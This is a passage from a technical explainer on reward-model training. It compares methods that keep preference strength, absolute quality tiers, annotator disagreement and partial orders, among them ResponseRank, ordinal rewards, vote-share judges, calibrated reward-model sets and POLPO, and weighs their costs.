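The strength signal can be almost anything a developer has already recorded. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals on MultiPref and compared each with Bradley-Terry training over 30 runs. Ranking pairs by annotator agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points and matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time didn't work, possibly because annotators were also answering other questions about each pair.

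A developer who wants to use agreement to rank pairs has to save the votes before filtering, because every pair that passes a unanimity filter has the same level of agreement. ResponseRank also discards ties. It doesn't limit the size of the gaps, since doubling them all in the example would raise the probability. Kaufmann and colleagues propose testing spacing directly by measuring the correlation between true and predicted gaps, but this requires known true values, which real preference data lack.

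### Restoring the absolute level

In winner-loser data, a decent response and a terrible one can look the same if both appear only as losers. Labeling each response's quality on its own distinguishes them without further comparisons. The helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference do this, as do the quality thresholds in the two-anchor reward models described earlier.

Absolute labels also give scores a fixed meaning. The regression models' scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a score of −10 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

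*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines absolute ratings with comparisons. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which it reads from the probabilities the language model assigns to the nine digits. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is the chance that its rating is higher:

P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen gets i) × P(rejected gets less than i)

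where the sum runs over the ratings i. If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 75%. Training on pairs alone raises this chance by pushing winners toward 9 and losers toward 1, so it doesn't fix where a middling response belongs.

Tier labels mark each response as bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9), and training steers the rating probabilities toward the matching range. Training therefore steers a normal response toward the middle even when it loses to a good one. Developers can mix labeled and unlabeled pairs, so they don't have to label everything.

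The fall in calibration error mentioned earlier, from 26.7% to 5.2%, overstates the benefit of the tiers. The baseline is listed only as Qwen-2.5-32B, apparently the original language model before any reward training, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings are better calibrated than Bradley-Terry scores. The fall from 10.6% to 5.2% is a fairer measure, because both of those models use the new method. Even that may overstate the benefit, since GPT-4o helped label both the training and test responses.

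Tiers had mixed effects on accuracy. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the uneven results to errors in the automatic labels. When six human experts labeled role-play dialogues instead, tiers raised the average score on a role-play test from 68.1% to 70.2%. Three tiers are still coarse, and ranking two normal responses requires comparing them.

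### Restoring disagreement

A judge can learn how opinion splits even if each training pair has only one vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train language models to state the share of people who would prefer a response. One version learns by imitation from pairs with ten votes each. The other uses reinforcement learning on pairs with a single vote, with the reward

1 − (p − y)²

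where p is the stated probability that A wins, and y is 1 if the voter chose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. A judge that always answers 100% earns an average reward of 0.70, one that answers 50% earns 0.75, and one that answers 70% earns 0.79. No other answer earns more, so the best strategy is to report the true share.

This works only if the dissenting votes are still in the data. After a three-annotator unanimity filter, the judge would learn the inflated 93% share calculated earlier.

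Li and colleagues used the same number of votes for both versions, 50,000, spread over 5,000 prompts for imitation and 50,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The table shows two error measures, where lower is better. It includes temperature scaling, which divides an existing judge's outputs by a constant.

| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
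|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 8.3% | 0.117 | 15.3% |
| Imitation, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 9.7% | 0.114 | 13.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 8.8% | 0.089 | 10.2% |

One vote on each of many pairs was more useful than ten votes on each of a few, although the two versions also used different training methods. For Gemma, temperature scaling gave slightly better calibration with almost no extra computation. The biggest weakness is that the "people" voting were a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given different personas. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on human labels, but only for agreement with the majority, which doesn't show whether the judges can predict how real people split.

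A single predicted share still doesn't show which views lie behind a split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. For the 70/30 pair, models with 70% of the weight would score A higher and the rest would score B higher.

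In the earlier example of brief, thorough and flawed answers, two functions with weights of 60% and 40% would match all three vote shares. Each function would also rank the answers coherently, with the flawed answer last for one group and second for the other. Developers can then train a language model on each function. They can show users several answers, let them choose a viewpoint, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.

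The method needs the share of votes on each pair but not the annotators' identities. It also doesn't need a function for every person, because Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. For example, the preferences of 25 people chosen at random would usually match the population's vote shares to within about 10 percentage points.

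Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build a set one model at a time, training each new model to reduce the remaining error. These sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function that always picks one side. That baseline is easy to beat, because such a function has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70/30 pair, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels could match that split exactly.

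Vote shares also aren't enough to identify the real groups. If 30% of people dissent on one prompt and 30% on another, we can't tell from the shares whether they are the same people. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any set of viewpoints that reproduces the votes, and these viewpoints may not match those of actual people.

### When neither response is better overall

Sometimes the criteria conflict, and no overall label is obviously right. In the earlier example of four responses rated for accuracy and clarity, the comparisons A–B and B–C involve trade-offs, while the other four have a clear winner. No response clearly beats all the others, so a filter that requires one that does would discard the whole group.

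Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO) keeps the four clear comparisons and leaves the other two open. Three complete rankings fit the clear comparisons: A, B, C, D; A, C, B, D; and B, A, C, D. The loss is

−log( total Plackett-Luce probability of all the rankings that fit )

using the same scores as DPO. If all four scores start equal, the 24 possible rankings are equally likely, so the total starts at 1/8, and training raises it without choosing among the three. A pair with a trade-off supplies no target, just as under a Pareto filter, but training doesn't force the two responses to tie. Comparisons between imperfect responses, such as C–D, stay in.

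The method requires a separate result for each criterion. In the experiments, automatic pass-or-fail checks provided these results. One task was to learn a version of FizzBuzz, a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each of 60 inputs served as a check.

POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in every run, after about 100,000 attempts. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs never reached 90% in 512,000 attempts. Training on the share of checks passed succeeded in 7 of 15 runs. With 3 and 11 as the two numbers, its programs passed 98% of the checks on average, but this single total hid the fact that they almost never handled 33, the one input below 60 that is a multiple of both.

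*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* also reports gains on ordinary programming tasks, where the new loss added less than 0.1% to training time. But human ratings are noisy, unlike program tests, which give the same result every time, and one mistaken rating can create or remove a dominance relation. POLPO would also have little to learn from if a developer scored responses on many loosely related qualities, because one response would rarely dominate another.

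### Costs and coverage

Two remedies from earlier sections need no new labels. A developer who has kept full rankings can train on them with a listwise loss, and changing the mix of sampled responses can widen the gaps that matter most. The table compares the remedies that add information.

| Remedy | Extra data | Extra computation | Order of middling responses | Calibration | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
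| Strength labels and ties | One more answer per comparison | Very little | Yes, if the winner meets every loser | Yes with ties or soft targets, not with a margin loss | No |
| ResponseRank | A strength signal, ideally several votes per pair | Little | Indirectly | Not established | No |
| Quality tiers | A label for some or all responses | Little | Between tiers only | Yes, for the tiers | No |
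| Judges that predict vote shares | Unfiltered votes, one per pair | Reinforcement learning | Not tested | Yes | Size of the split, not its cause |
| Sets of reward functions | Several votes per pair | Several reward models, and possibly several language models | Separately for each viewpoint | Yes, for vote shares | Yes |
| Partial orders | A result for each criterion | Very little | Where one response is clearly better | No | Leaves trade-offs open |

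The extra work of keeping gradations depends mostly on whether a model or people judge the data. A pipeline in which a reward model scores every candidate already has the gaps between scores and could derive tiers from them, so keeping them takes only storage. Human judges need more time for each extra question. The results from Li and colleagues favor using a fixed budget for human votes to collect single votes on more pairs rather than repeated votes on fewer. But sets of reward functions and ResponseRank's best signal both depend on repeated votes, so a developer who wants to represent disagreement probably needs at least some of them.
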